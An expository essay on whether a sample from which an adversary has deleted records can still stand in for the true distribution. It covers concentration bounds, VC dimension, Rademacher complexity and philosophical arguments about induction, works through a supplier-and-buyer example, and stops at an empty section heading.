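# Whether a finite sample can stand in for the true distribution when an adversary chooses which data are kept

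## The question, the parties and the terms

Statistical learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies when a finite set of observations supports conclusions about the process that produced them. Its standard results assume random sampling. If the observations come independently from one fixed source, and there are enough of them, the observed frequencies are probably close to the true probabilities and can stand in for them. Opinion polls, quality control and most of machine learning depend on some version of this reasoning.

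The reasoning assumes that the person drawing the conclusion sees the whole sample, but often she sees only what someone with an interest in the conclusion has chosen to pass on. A company publishes some of its trials, or a seller chooses which inspection reports to attach to an offer. Even if every observation she receives is genuine, the frequencies may be badly wrong. Learning theorists, statisticians, economists and philosophers have all studied when such a selection can stand in for the true distribution, mostly under different names and with different assumptions about what each party knows.

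### Three moves and three parties

In one example, a manufacturing process produces a faulty part 10% of the time. An inspector examines 1,000 parts and writes a record for each, and 100 of the records show a fault. The supplier reads all the records and gives some of them to a buyer, who wants to know how often the parts are faulty. A random sample of 1,000 parts would rarely contain exactly 100 faulty ones, but assuming it does separates the effect of the supplier's selection from the effect of chance.

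Suppose the supplier withholds 50 of the fault records and nothing else. The buyer receives 950 records, of which 50 show a fault, so the apparent fault rate falls by almost half, from 10% to 5.3%. The inspector would still confirm any record the buyer asked about.

The process generates the *complete sample* of n records, drawn independently from the true distribution. The *selector*, here the supplier, then removes some of them but cannot alter or invent records. The *learner*, here the buyer, sees only the remaining records, called the *kept sample*, and must estimate, predict or decide something from them. The *deletion budget*, η, is the largest fraction of the complete sample that the selector may remove. A supplier who can drop at most 50 of 1,000 records has a budget of 5%.

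Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the textbook protocol, in which the learner receives a random sample, returns a prediction rule, and then meets new cases from the same distribution. The selector adds a step by choosing which data to keep before the learner receives any, but it has no influence over the new cases. This asymmetry makes omission harmful. The buyer learns from records that the supplier picked, but the parts that later arrive at her warehouse come from the actual process, including its faults.

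Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025), in *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, express the same arrangement in symbols. An adversary is a function V, possibly randomized, that takes a sample S and returns another sample V(S). The adversary is *subtractive* if V(S) is always contained in S. They ignore the order of records but count repeats, so the 50 identical fault records in the example count as 50. The adversary's budget is the fraction of the complete sample that it removes.

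Economists and computer scientists who study incentives call the parties an agent and a principal. The main illustration in *When Samples Are Strategically Selected* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2019) is a department chair who has time to read three of a job candidate's papers and asks a colleague which three. The colleague wants the candidate interviewed, so he names the best ones. He forges nothing, but if the candidate has written 50 papers, he withholds 94% of the complete sample. Researchers in robust statistics usually consider an adversary who withholds only a small fraction. The set-up is the same, but intuitions about one case may not carry over to the other.

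### The vocabulary

A *distribution* assigns a probability to every possible record. If a record shows only whether a part failed, the true distribution in the example is 10% "fault" and 90% "sound".

Draws are *independent* when no draw affects another, as with repeated throws of one ten-sided die. A machine that overheats after each fault, and so produces faults in runs, does not give independent draws. Learning theory also assumes that every draw comes from the same distribution. Together the two conditions are called i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed". Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, remarks that this already works as a kind of "uniformity of nature" assumption, the premise that philosophers since Hume have looked for behind every inference from observed to unobserved cases. How often real data meet the assumption is disputed.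 Even if it holds fully, the selector remains a problem, because the process in the example is perfectly uniform and the buyer is still misled.

The *empirical distribution* of a sample gives each record equal weight, so its probabilities are the observed frequencies. The complete sample's empirical distribution has 10% faults, and the kept sample's has 5.3%.

The *true error* of a prediction rule is the probability that it gets a new case wrong. Its *sample error* is the fraction of records in a given sample that it gets wrong. The rule "every part is sound" has a true error of 10%, a sample error of 10% on the complete sample, and a sample error of 5.3% on the kept one. Textbooks call these quantities risk and empirical risk. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) reserves "risk" for data from an honest source and uses "disagreement rate" when the source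 may be faulty. The distinction is useful here because the buyer computes how often a rule disagrees with the 950 records the supplier let through, and that rate need not be close to how often the rule will get new parts wrong.

*Empirical risk minimisation*, the most basic method of learning, means choosing from a fixed class of rules the one that makes the fewest errors on the sample. In Seldin's example, the rule is a cut-off on homework grades that predicts who will pass the final exam, and it is chosen to fit last year's students.

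Suppose each inspection record also states whether the part came out of a hot oven. This added detail lets us show what a selector can do to this method. Of the 1,000 parts, 150 were hot, and 90 of those failed. Of the 850 cool parts, 10 failed. The buyer considers two rules.

- "No part is faulty" makes 100 errors on the complete sample, one for each fault.
- "Hot parts are faulty" makes 70 errors: the 60 hot parts that were sound and the 10 cool parts that failed.

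On the complete sample, empirical risk minimisation picks the second rule. The supplier then withholds 50 records of hot, faulty parts. On the remaining records, the first rule makes 50 errors and the second still makes 70, so the same method, correctly applied, picks the first. If the counts in the complete sample match the true probabilities, the buyer ends up with a rule that errs 10% of the time when she could have used one that errs 7% of the time.

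In the *realizable case*, the truth belongs to the class the learner considers. For prediction rules, this means that some rule in the class makes no errors. Both of the buyer's rules make errors, so her problem is not realizable. It would be if every hot part failed and every cool one was sound. Lechner and colleagues apply the term to estimating a whole distribution, where it means that the true distribution belongs to a known class. The true fault rate is 10%, so a buyer who allows for any rate between 0% and 20% is in the realizable case, while one who is certain that the rate is below 8% is not.

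*Total variation distance* measures how far apart two distributions are by the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If every record is either "fault" or "sound", the distance between a 10% fault rate and a 5.3% fault rate is 4.7 percentage points. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021) gives an equivalent definition. If one record is drawn from each distribution, and the draws are coordinated so that they agree as often as possible, the distance is the probability that they differ.

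### Omitting, adding, altering and losing

A supplier who wants the fault rate to look like 5.3% has other ways to get there.

| What happens to the 1,000 records | What the buyer receives | Apparent fault rate |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier omits 50 fault records | 50 faults in 950 records | 5.3% |
| The supplier invents 900 sound records | 100 faults in 1,900 records | 5.3% |
| The supplier relabels 47 fault records as sound | 53 faults in 1,000 records | 5.3% |
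| A leak destroys 50 records at random | about 95 faults in 950 records | about 10% |

Invention and relabelling give the buyer false records, which she can in principle detect. Digital signatures would prevent both, because they let anyone check that a record comes from the inspector and hasn't been changed since, but they don't prevent records from being withheld. Zhang and colleagues make this point about whole samples. *Exploiting the Data Gap* (Koyuncu, Gittens and colleagues, 2024) makes it about single entries in a data set. When contributors sign their data, an adversary can no longer add or modify entries but can still hide them. The only sign of omission is a low count, which the buyer can notice only if she knows how many records there should be.

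Statisticians call the first three rows subtractive contamination, additive contamination and label noise. The model in which a stronger adversary may replace a fixed fraction of the records with anything is called "strong contamination" or "nasty noise". Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, fit all of these into one scheme by assigning a cost to each possible change and requiring that the average cost per record not exceed 1. For a selector, turning a record into a blank costs 1/η and every other change has infinite cost. With a budget η of 5%, each deletion costs 20, so a selector with 1,000 records can delete at most 50, for a total cost of 1,000 and an average of 1 per record.

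Authors disagree about what counts as "noise". Diochnos uses the term when a random mechanism decides which records an adversary gets the chance to tamper with, and calls it poisoning when the adversary has a budget and picks its own targets. By that definition, a supplier who chooses particular fault records to remove from the file is poisoning the data, though Blanc, Lange and colleagues call the same act "subtractive noise".

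Accidental loss is the oldest of these subjects, and statisticians classify it by what the loss depends on. *Linear Regression under Missing or Corrupted Coordinates*, a 2025 paper on missing data and robust statistics, describes the classification that Donald Rubin introduced. Data are missing *completely at random* if the loss has nothing to do with their content, as with the leak. They are missing *at random*, a confusing name, if the loss depends only on values the analyst can still see. For example, the night shift may lose more test results, but the log shows which shift made each part. In all other cases the data are missing *not at random*, as when fault reports are lost more often because they take longer to write.

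A selector who removes faults because they are faults falls into the last group, as do many people with no intention to deceive, such as patients who drop out of a trial because they feel worse. Unlike these patients or a forgetful clerk, the selector can tailor the omissions to the buyer's method of analysis. The supplier's omissions also leave no empty row, whereas missing-data methods usually deal with a visible gap, such as a row with an empty cell. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems, observes that missing data can always be treated as a special case of contaminated data, by filling the gaps with arbitrary values and calling those values outliers, though this may waste information. The buyer cannot do even that unless she knows how many gaps there are.

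### What the answer depends on

Whether the buyer should trust her 950 records depends on several facts, starting with how many records were removed. A supplier who drops one fault record barely changes the frequencies, but one who drops all 100 leaves no faults in the file.

The learner may or may not know that number. If the contract called for 1,000 inspections and the buyer receives 950 records, she can tell that 50 are missing. She may know only an upper limit, or nothing. Zhang and colleagues point out that a principal who does not know how many samples the agent holds cannot tell whether he has submitted them all. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) treats an exactly known level of contamination and one known only to lie within a range as separate problems.

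Selectors also differ in when they choose their rule. An *oblivious selector* fixes its rule before anyone draws the sample. The supplier might decide in January, for example, to discard each of the year's fault records with probability one half. Vallinayagam and colleagues call this "selective censoring". The surviving records are still independent draws, but from a different distribution, one with a fault rate of 5.3%. An *adaptive selector* sees the complete sample before choosing what to remove. If it finds 97 faults it can remove 47, and if it finds 92 it can remove 42, so the buyer always sees exactly 50, whereas the number would vary between samples if the records were independent draws. It can also remove the 50 records that would most have changed the buyer's mind.

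Which records those are depends on what the selector wants. The supplier wants the file to show a low fault rate, while a rival bidder with access to the same file would drop sound records and leave the faults. The colleague in the hiring example wants an interview for his candidate whether or not the candidate is good. Lechner and colleagues assume no particular motive. Their learner commits to a method first and must then cope with every adversary in a given class, including the one best suited to defeat that method. This assumption is safer but often pessimistic, because a learner who knows what the selector wants can infer something from the selector's choices.

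The last fact is what the learner wants to know. She may want to estimate the fault rate, decide between two candidate rates, predict which parts will fail, or reconstruct the whole distribution of faults by machine, shift and temperature. The same 50 missing records can ruin one of these tasks and leave another unaffected. If the buyer only wants to know whether the process can ever produce a cracked casing, one genuine record of a cracked casing is enough, however many other records the supplier has withheld.

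## How closely a complete random sample matches its distribution

Even if the supplier had passed on all 1,000 inspection records, the buyer would not know the true fault rate, because a process that fails 10% of the time can produce 92 faults in one run of 1,000 parts and 111 in the next. That error would remain even with an honest supplier, so it is the natural baseline for measuring the harm a selector does.

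### One frequency

"Close enough" takes two numbers. The tolerance, ε, is the largest gap between the observed and the true frequency that the buyer can live with. The failure probability, δ, is the risk she will run of getting a sample that misses by more. In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved an inequality that ties both to the number of records. If n records are independent and each shows a fault with the same probability p, then

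probability that the observed frequency misses p by ε or more ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

For 1,000 records and a tolerance of 0.05, the exponent is −2 × 1,000 × 0.0025 = −5, and 2e^(−5) is about 0.013. If the true fault rate is 10%, the probability that the inspector finds fewer than 51 or more than 149 faults is at most about 1.3%.

The bound does not depend on how many parts the factory makes, and the buyer can use it without knowing p. A sample of n = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) records is enough for tolerance ε and failure probability δ, so any two of these quantities determine the third. Halving the tolerance takes four times as many records, but cutting the failure probability from 1.3% to one in a million at the same tolerance takes only about 2,900 records instead of 1,000. At the conventional failure probability of 5%, 1,000 records give a tolerance of 4.3 percentage points.

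Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every p, including rates near 50%, where frequencies fluctuate most, so its bound is very conservative for a process with a 10% fault rate. The actual chance that the sample's fault rate differs from the true rate by five percentage points or more is below one in a million.

The 98.7% is a probability that applies before the inspection takes place, because the sample is random and the true rate is not. Seldin warns against the common mistake of reading it as the probability that the true rate lies near the frequency in one particular file. The figure also does not carry over to a file that somebody has read and then edited.

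### Many questions at once

The buyer usually has more than one question, and a sample that is probably good for each question on its own may still be bad for at least one of them. Seldin compares prediction rules to archers. If a coach lets each archer shoot once and sends the one with the best shot to a competition, a poor archer may be chosen through luck, and this becomes more likely as the number of poor archers grows. Similarly, the rule with the fewest errors on a sample has probably been somewhat lucky on that sample, so its sample error tends to understate its true error.

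The usual remedy is the *union bound*, by which the probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. A buyer with M questions can allow each a failure probability of δ/M, and Hoeffding's inequality then gives a tolerance of √(ln(2M/δ)/(2n)) that holds for all M questions at once. The tolerance grows slowly with M because M appears only inside a logarithm. With 1,000 records and δ at 5%, it is 4.3 percentage points for one question, 7.3 for a thousand and 9.4 for a million.

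*Uniform convergence* means that every frequency in a class of questions is close to its true probability at the same time. It justifies empirical risk minimisation, which is choosing the rule with the fewest sample errors. If no rule's sample error is off by more than ε, the chosen rule's true error is within 2ε of the best in the class. The buyer's two rules had true errors of 10% and 7%, so a tolerance just under 1.5 points ensures she picks the better one. By the union bound, about 9,700 records suffice for that. With 1,000 she may well pick correctly, but this argument does not guarantee it.

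She must also fix her list of rules before looking at the records. Suppose she reads the file and then proposes the rule "a part is faulty if its serial number is on one of these 100 fault records". The rule makes no errors on the sample. On new parts, which have different serial numbers, it always predicts "sound" and so is wrong 10% of the time. To cover such a rule in advance, she would have to list one rule for each subset of the 1,000 serial numbers. That makes 2^1000 rules, which would raise the tolerance to 59 points.

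### Infinitely many questions

Counting individual rules does not work when a class is infinite. If each record gives the oven temperature, the buyer might consider the rule "parts hotter than t are faulty" for every number t. But 1,000 records with different temperatures divide these rules into only 1,001 groups, because two cut-offs between the same neighbouring temperatures give every record the same label. Seldin explains that it is enough to count the groups, because only the choice of group depends on the data and choosing a rule within a group introduces no bias.

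Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis found the quantity that controls the number of distinguishable rules, now called the *VC dimension*. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) takes its formal definition from their 1971 paper. The VC dimension of a class is the largest number d for which the rules in the class can label some set of d points yes or no in all 2^d possible ways. The cut-off rules have a VC dimension of 1, because they can label a single part either way but can never label the cooler of two parts faulty and the hotter one sound. Rules of the form "parts between s and t degrees are faulty" have a VC dimension of 2, because any interval that contains the coolest and hottest of three parts also contains the middle one.

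Once n exceeds d, the number of labellings grows roughly like n to the power d instead of doubling with each record. For the interval rules and 1,000 records it is 500,501, whereas 2^1000 has 302 digits. A union-type bound is then small enough to be useful. Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026) quote a version in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*. With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest gap between sample error and true error in a class of VC dimension d is at most a constant times √((d + log(1/δ))/n). The sample size for a tolerance ε is therefore of order d/ε², plus a term for the failure probability, so a class with twice the VC dimension needs about twice as many records. If the VC dimension is infinite, no sample size gives a guarantee that holds for every distribution.

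### When some rule makes no errors

Much smaller samples are enough in the realizable case, where one rule in the class is always right. The learner can then discard every rule that makes any error on the sample and choose among the rest, which theorists call *consistent* rules.

A rule that errs on 1% of new parts has a probability of 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000, of making no errors on 1,000 independent records. If the class has 1,000 rules, the chance that any rule with a true error of 1% or more fits every record is at most 4.3%. The buyer can therefore be more than 95% confident that every consistent rule has a true error below 1%, whereas in the general case the same number of rules and records left a tolerance of 7.3 percentage points. The bound is tighter here because one contrary record is enough to eliminate a bad rule, while telling a 7% error rate from a 10% one requires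 estimating both.

For infinite classes, the error of every consistent rule is at most of order d log(n/d)/n. *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty, 2026) quotes a textbook version with an explicit constant, which states that with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most 100 × (d log(n/d) + log(1/δ))/n. For the interval rules and 1,000 records, this bound is greater than 1 and therefore uninformative. It falls below 10% only at about 22,000 records. Such bounds are more useful for judging how the error shrinks as data accumulate than for estimating its size in a given file.

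For some classes, the logarithmic factor is unavoidable with some consistent rules. More elaborate methods remove it and reach an error of order d/n, either by taking a majority vote among rules fitted to parts of the sample or by predicting each new case from a graph of all the labellings still possible. No method can improve on that order in general.

### A whole cumulative distribution

For a measured quantity, such as the thickness of a casing, the buyer may want the entire *cumulative distribution function*, the curve that gives, for every t, the share of casings no thicker than t. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the largest vertical gap between the true curve and the curve computed from the sample:

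probability that the gap exceeds ε at any t ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

The right-hand side is the same as in Hoeffding's inequality, so the 1,000 records that put one share within 4.3 points of the truth do so for every thickness at once, with the same 5% failure probability. This bound on the failure probability doesn't grow with the number of questions, as it would under the union bound, because questions of the form "is it no thicker than t?" overlap so much that a sample that answers one accurately is likely to answer its neighbours accurately too.

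*Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) presents the inequality as a band around the observed curve that contains the entire true curve with high probability. The buyer can use this band to bound percentiles, and it places the true median thickness between roughly the 46th and 54th percentiles of her sample.

Aryeh Dvoretzky, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved the inequality in 1956 without specifying its constant factor. Two other statisticians conjectured the best value in 1958, and Pascal Massart confirmed it in 1990, with a mild restriction on the one-sided version. Reeve (2024), in *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality*, removed the restriction and added a bound that adapts to the part of the curve the learner cares about. With 1,000 records and a 5% failure probability, the one-sided inequality allows the observed share to exceed the true one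 by up to 3.9 points. Where the true share is at most 1%, Reeve's bound reduces this to 0.9 points, though an error that large would still nearly double a share of 1%.

### Closeness depends on the questions

Total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to the same event, cannot show how closely a sample of continuous data matches its source, because it always equals 1, its largest possible value. Suppose the records give each part's weight to unlimited precision, so that no exact weight has positive probability. The event that a part has exactly one of the 1,000 weights in the file then has probability 1 under the empirical distribution and 0 under the true one. The distance would still be 1 after a million records. Yet the 1,000-record file gives the share of parts below any chosen weight to within 4.3 percentage points.

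Bun and colleagues resolve the conflict with a distance that depends on a class of yes-or-no questions. The distance between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probability of "yes" under P and under Q for any question in the class. They call it *fooling distance* because, when it is small, someone who may ask only those questions can mistake one distribution for the other. If the class contains every possible question, fooling distance equals total variation distance. Uniform convergence means that the fooling distance between the empirical and the true distribution is small.

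A drawback of a restricted class is that two different distributions can be at distance zero. If the only question is whether a part is faulty, two processes that each produce faulty parts 10% of the time are indistinguishable, even if one's faults all come from hot ovens and the other's have nothing to do with heat.

Sometimes the buyer can still have a guarantee in total variation distance. If a record can take only k different values, the class of all questions has VC dimension k, and on the order of k/ε² records are enough to bring the distance within ε. This is practical when the only values are "fault" and "sound", but not when each record has 60 yes-or-no attributes, which have 2^60 combinations. Even testing in total variation whether all these combinations are equally likely takes on the order of 2^30 records, or about a billion.

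The learner can also assume more about the true distribution. Any two distributions differ by their full total variation distance on the question of whether a record falls where the first has the higher density. If the learner knows that the true distribution belongs to a particular family, she can collect this question for every pair of members. When the resulting class has finite VC dimension, as Bun and colleagues note for densities that are low-degree polynomials, closeness on the class amounts to closeness in total variation between members of the family. The empirical distribution is still not a member, but the learner can choose the member that agrees best with it on those questions.

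### Measuring a class on the data

VC dimension depends only on the class, so a bound based on it must allow for the worst distribution. *Rademacher complexity* also depends on where the data fall. For a given sample, a fair coin flip gives each record a sign, +1 or −1, and each question's answers are also coded as +1 and −1. For each set of flips, one takes the question whose answers correlate most strongly with the signs, whether positively or negatively. The complexity is the size of that correlation, averaged over all possible flips. Because the signs are random, it measures how well the class can fit noise.

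A class containing a single question has a complexity of about 0.025 on 1,000 records. If the class contains every question and no two records are identical, some question always matches the signs perfectly and the complexity is 1. Between these extremes, the complexity also depends on the distribution. Suppose a factory has 500 machines and the buyer considers every rule that depends only on which machine made the part. This class has a VC dimension of 500. If each machine made two of the 1,000 parts, the complexity is 0.5. If two machines made 500 parts each, the same class has a complexity of about 0.036.

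With high probability, the largest gap between sample and truth is at most the Rademacher complexity plus a term of order √(log(1/δ)/n). Bun and colleagues use this bound in a procedure where the learner draws a sample somewhat larger than m and computes the complexity of her class on it. If the complexity exceeds ε/2, she declines to answer. Otherwise she uses the empirical distribution in place of the true one. With probability at least 1 − δ, she either declines or is within ε of the truth on every question in the class, and she will not decline if the average complexity for samples of size m is at most ε/4.

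A learner can thus check from her own data whether she has enough of it for her questions, but this check does not detect whether somebody has edited the data. The computation uses the positions of the records and random signs, not the frequencies, so the supplier's 950 records would pass about as easily as the inspector's 1,000.

The same paper shows that the measure also roughly determines how many fresh draws are needed to decide whether an unknown distribution equals a given reference. If the complexity at sample size m is at most ε/16, about m draws plus a term of order log(1/δ)/ε² suffice. If it is above 4ε, and m is not too small, every method needs at least an order of √m draws. The proof of this lower bound draws m records from the reference and splits them at random into two parts. High complexity means that some question in the class gets clearly different answers on the two parts,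 so at least one part, treated as a distribution, is far from the reference. But far fewer than √m draws from that part will almost never include the same record twice, and without repeats they look just like draws from the reference. The gap between m and √m remains open in general.

### What the guarantee leaves out

A tolerance of 4.3 points is too coarse for an event whose probability is far below 4.3%. If one casing in 1,000 cracks, a complete sample of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of containing no cracked casings. If the buyer finds none, she has evidence against a crack rate above 0.3%, which would have had at least a 95% chance of producing one, but she still can't distinguish a rate of one in 1,000 from one in 100,000.

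Subgroups raise a similar difficulty because they contain fewer records. In the complete sample, 90 of the 150 hot parts failed, a rate of 60%. Hoeffding's inequality applies with n = 150 instead of 1,000, so the tolerance grows to 11 points. A buyer who divides the file by oven, shift and machine will soon have groups of five or ten records, whose frequencies may be far from the true rates.

The guarantee also does not cover questions outside the class. A sample may closely match the distribution for every temperature cut-off but match it very poorly for rules that depend on serial numbers.

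Finally, the guarantee allows the sample to miss by more than the stated tolerance in up to 5% of inspections, and the file may show no sign of it. Seldin gives the extreme example of a fair coin that lands heads 1,000 times in a row. Someone who does not know the coin is fair can do nothing about this, though it happens rarely.

### Where the proof needs random sampling

Hoeffding's proof, as Seldin presents it, bounds the chance of a large excess of faults over the expected number using the average value of e^(λ × excess), where λ is a positive number. This exponential is a product with one factor for each record. If the records are independent, the average of the product equals the product of the averages, and each average is easy to bound because a single record can contribute only 0 or 1. Choosing the λ that makes the bound tightest then gives the inequality. Without independence, the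 average no longer splits into factors, and the inequality can fail. For example, if one morning's calibration decided whether all the day's parts were faulty, a thousand records from that day would show a fault rate of 0% or 100%.

Some kinds of dependence between draws don't weaken the bound. If the inspector takes 1,000 parts from a finite batch without putting any back, each draw changes the odds for the next, but the same bound holds for the batch's fault rate. An early run of faults leaves fewer faults in the batch, which pulls the frequency back towards the true value.

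The proof for a whole class of questions uses an additional technique, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) and *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) both describe.

1. Imagine a second sample of n independent draws from the same distribution, a "ghost sample" that nobody actually collects. On average, the largest gap between the real sample and the truth is no bigger than the largest gap between the two samples. This replaces the unknown probabilities with frequencies.
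2. Pair each real record with a ghost record and flip a coin to decide whether they trade places. All 2n records are independent draws from one distribution, so trading places changes no probability. The gap between the samples is now a sum with random signs, which Rademacher complexity measures.
3. Hold the 2n records fixed, so that only the coins are random. The class can label these records in a limited number of ways. Apply Hoeffding's inequality to each labelling and add up the failure probabilities.
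4. Pass from the average gap to a gap that holds with high probability. Replacing one of n independent records moves any frequency by at most 1/n, so the largest gap seldom strays far from its average.

*Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) contains a version of this argument checked by the proof assistant Lean, including the random signs and the step from a bound on the average to one that holds with high probability. The reasoning is sound, so a selector can make the bound fail only by violating its assumptions.

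The supplier's omissions invalidate the step of the proof that exchanges records between the buyer's file and the ghost sample. A record in the file shows a fault 5.3% of the time and a fresh draw from the process 10% of the time, so exchanging them changes the probabilities. If an oblivious supplier discards each fault record with probability one half, the proof would still work with a ghost sample drawn from the distribution of the surviving records. But the buyer's guarantee would then apply to that distribution instead of the process, and more records would only bring her estimate closer to 5.3%. With an adaptive selector, the surviving records may not even be independent.

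The guarantee for the complete sample still holds, because nothing the supplier does later changes what the inspector found. The buyer could use it too if she knew the most that the omissions could have changed the frequencies. That maximum depends on the deletion budget.

Larsen and colleagues study an adversary that reads n random records and then adds others of its choice, all correctly labelled, so the random records all stay in the file. In the realizable case, consistent rules keep their error guarantee of order d log(n/d)/n however many records the adversary adds, because a rule that fits the enlarged file also fits the n random records inside it. Methods that do better on purely random data lose more of their accuracy. Majority votes can fall back to the slower rate, and the graph-based method can err on a quarter of new cases even for a class of VC dimension 1. The argument for consistent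 rules fails when a selector removes records instead of adding them, because a rule that fits the kept sample need not fit the missing records. A rule with a true error of 1% will typically make about ten errors on 1,000 random records, and if a supplier withholds those ten, the rule will make no errors on the rest.

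## When the way a sample was chosen can be ignored

The guarantees for a complete sample assume that chance alone decided which parts the inspector examined. A buyer with a file of 950 records may be unable to confirm this. She may not know who compiled the file, how many records it once held or whether anyone removed some. She has to decide what to assume about the file before she can work out how wrong it might be.

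One answer is that a person may treat any large sample as typical until she has a reason not to. Philosophers have debated this since the 1940s, as part of the older dispute over whether anything justifies drawing conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones.

### Most large subsets match their population

Donald Williams made the argument in *The Ground of Induction* (1947), and David Stove developed it in *The Rationality of Induction* (1986). Campbell and Franklin defend it in *Randomness and the Justification of Induction* (2004) with the example of a barrel of 100,000 balls, a third of them blue, a third yellow and a third black. Someone who takes out 1,000 balls could get any of about 10^2430 different sets, and in more than 99.7% of them the share of every colour is within five percentage points of one third. If she knows nothing else about her set, she can be 99.7% confident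 that it is one of these.

This last step relies on the *proportional syllogism*. If 99 of the 100 balls in a barrel are red, and someone knows nothing about a ball except that it comes from the barrel, she should be 99% confident that it is red. Williams applied the same reasoning to whole samples, treating a sample as one of all the possible subsets of a given size. Most of those subsets match the population, so the sample probably does too.

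Closeness between the sample's proportions and the population's is symmetric, so someone who has seen only the 1,000 balls in front of her can conclude that the whole barrel probably has a similar mix of colours. The count holds for any mixture of colours and any finite number of balls.

Williams and Stove assume only that the learner has no relevant information about how her sample arose, whereas Hoeffding's inequality assumes random draws. The 99.7% is how confident she can reasonably be, given what she knows. It need not equal how often any physical procedure succeeds.

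### The randomness objection

Alice Ambrose and Frederick Will replied in 1948 that the count is irrelevant unless every subset has the same chance of becoming the sample. Marcus Giaquinto repeated the objection in a 1987 review of Stove's book, using ravens as an example. Suppose many ravens are not black, but the non-black ones live in remote regions and observers mistake them for other birds. Most large subsets of all ravens still match the population, but the subsets that observers collect contain too many black ones.

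Indurkhya (1990), in *Some remarks on the Rationality of Induction*, also finds an unstated assumption of randomness in Stove's proof. He connects it to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who called an object "grue" if it is green and observed before a certain date, or blue and not observed before then. Every green emerald seen before that date is also grue, so the same observations support two incompatible predictions about later emeralds. Indurkhya argues that a similar problem affects any sample drawn from a predetermined part of the population. For example, if all the buyer's records come from the day shift, they fit the hypothesis that 5% of all parts are faulty just as well as the hypothesis that 5% are faulty by day and 40% by night. A million more day-shift records would not help her choose between the two.

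Campbell and Franklin reply that the critics ask for too much. Williams had already called the demand for a sample known to be unbiased "extortionate and self-contradictory", because anyone who knew that her sample matched the population would not need to infer anything from it. They think the weaker demand that every subset be equally likely is also unnecessary, and that it is enough to have no reason to suspect bias. Suppose someone feels for the numbers on the balls in the 100-ball barrel and always takes number 85. Her method is not random, but if she has no idea what colour number 85 is, she can still be 99% confident that it is red.

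*An Argument By Stove Against Inductive Scepticism* clarifies when this reply works. In one example, a tube holds 100 balls in single file, 99 white and one black, and a person takes the ball at the left-hand end. Her choice is fixed, but if whoever loaded the tube chose the black ball's position at random, she should still be 99% confident of getting a white one. In another example, an urn holds 999 white balls in one compartment and one black ball in another, and she knows that her hand is in the black ball's compartment. She would be foolish to expect a white ball, even though 99.9% of the balls in the urn are white. The essay proves that her confidence should match the proportion of white balls if she has excellent reasons to think that she is as likely to get any particular white ball as any particular black one. Either a random choice or a random arrangement can supply such reasons.

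Campbell and Franklin also argue that anyone who trusts random samples already accepts their reasoning. Such a person infers that a sample probably matches the population because most randomly chosen large samples do, while Campbell and Franklin infer it because most large samples do. The two inferences have the same form, but new information affects them differently. If a lottery picked the records, learning that the supplier wanted a low fault rate need not reduce the buyer's confidence, because the supplier's wishes had no effect on the lottery. If she relied only on the fact that most large samples match, the same discovery takes away her reason for relying on it.

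*The Problem of Induction*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, regards a different step as more problematic. Ian Hacking and Patrick Maher object that a method can be right for most samples without being credible for the particular sample drawn. If someone draws 1,000 blue balls from a barrel that she has good reason to think contains three colours in equal parts, she shouldn't be 99.7% confident that her sample matches the barrel. To find the probability that a given sample matches, she needs to specify how plausible each mixture was before she looked, and counting subsets does not provide that.

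### A selector with a motive

Campbell and Franklin describe a dog that fetches one ball from the barrel with 99 red balls. If its owner knows that somebody trained the dog to avoid red, she cannot expect a red ball, however many there are. If she has no reason to suspect such training, they hold that she can still be 99% confident of red. The mere possibility of training is not a reason to suspect it, since somebody could equally well have trained the dog to avoid yellow or blue.

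The buyer knows which records the supplier would prefer to leave out, so the possible biases do not cancel and she cannot ignore the supplier's influence in this way.

The presumption can fail badly. Of all the ways to keep 950 of the 1,000 records, only about one in 10^56 leaves as few as 50 of the 100 faults, because all 50 omitted records must be faults. However rare such subsets are, a supplier who wants one can produce it in a minute by sorting the records and removing 50 faults. A buyer who reasoned from the count alone would wrongly think such a file practically impossible. The share of subsets that match gives the probability of a match only if the choice of subset does not depend on whether it matches.

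Philosophers of probability would say that the buyer has used the wrong reference class. Hans Reichenbach recommended the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. In an example from Williamson (2022), *Direct Inference and Probabilistic Accounts of Induction*, 17% of 21-year-olds develop a cough within a year, but 97% of those with tuberculosis do, so 97% is the relevant figure for a 21-year-old known to have tuberculosis. The buyer's file belongs to the class of all 950-record subsets and also to the much narrower class of subsets that this supplier would hand over, but she has statistics only for the wide class. The rule as Williamson states it applies only when the learner has no more pertinent information, and the supplier's motive is more pertinent.

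A motivated selector can do no harm if the property does not vary. John Norton's material theory of induction, which *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?* defends, holds that particular facts about a subject justify each induction. One sample of bismuth is enough to establish the melting point of all bismuth, because bismuth is an element and most elements have a uniform melting point. A seller who chose which piece of bismuth to send could not mislead the buyer about its melting point, but a supplier whose process makes both sound and faulty parts could mislead her by sending only sound ones.

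### How much suspicion is enough

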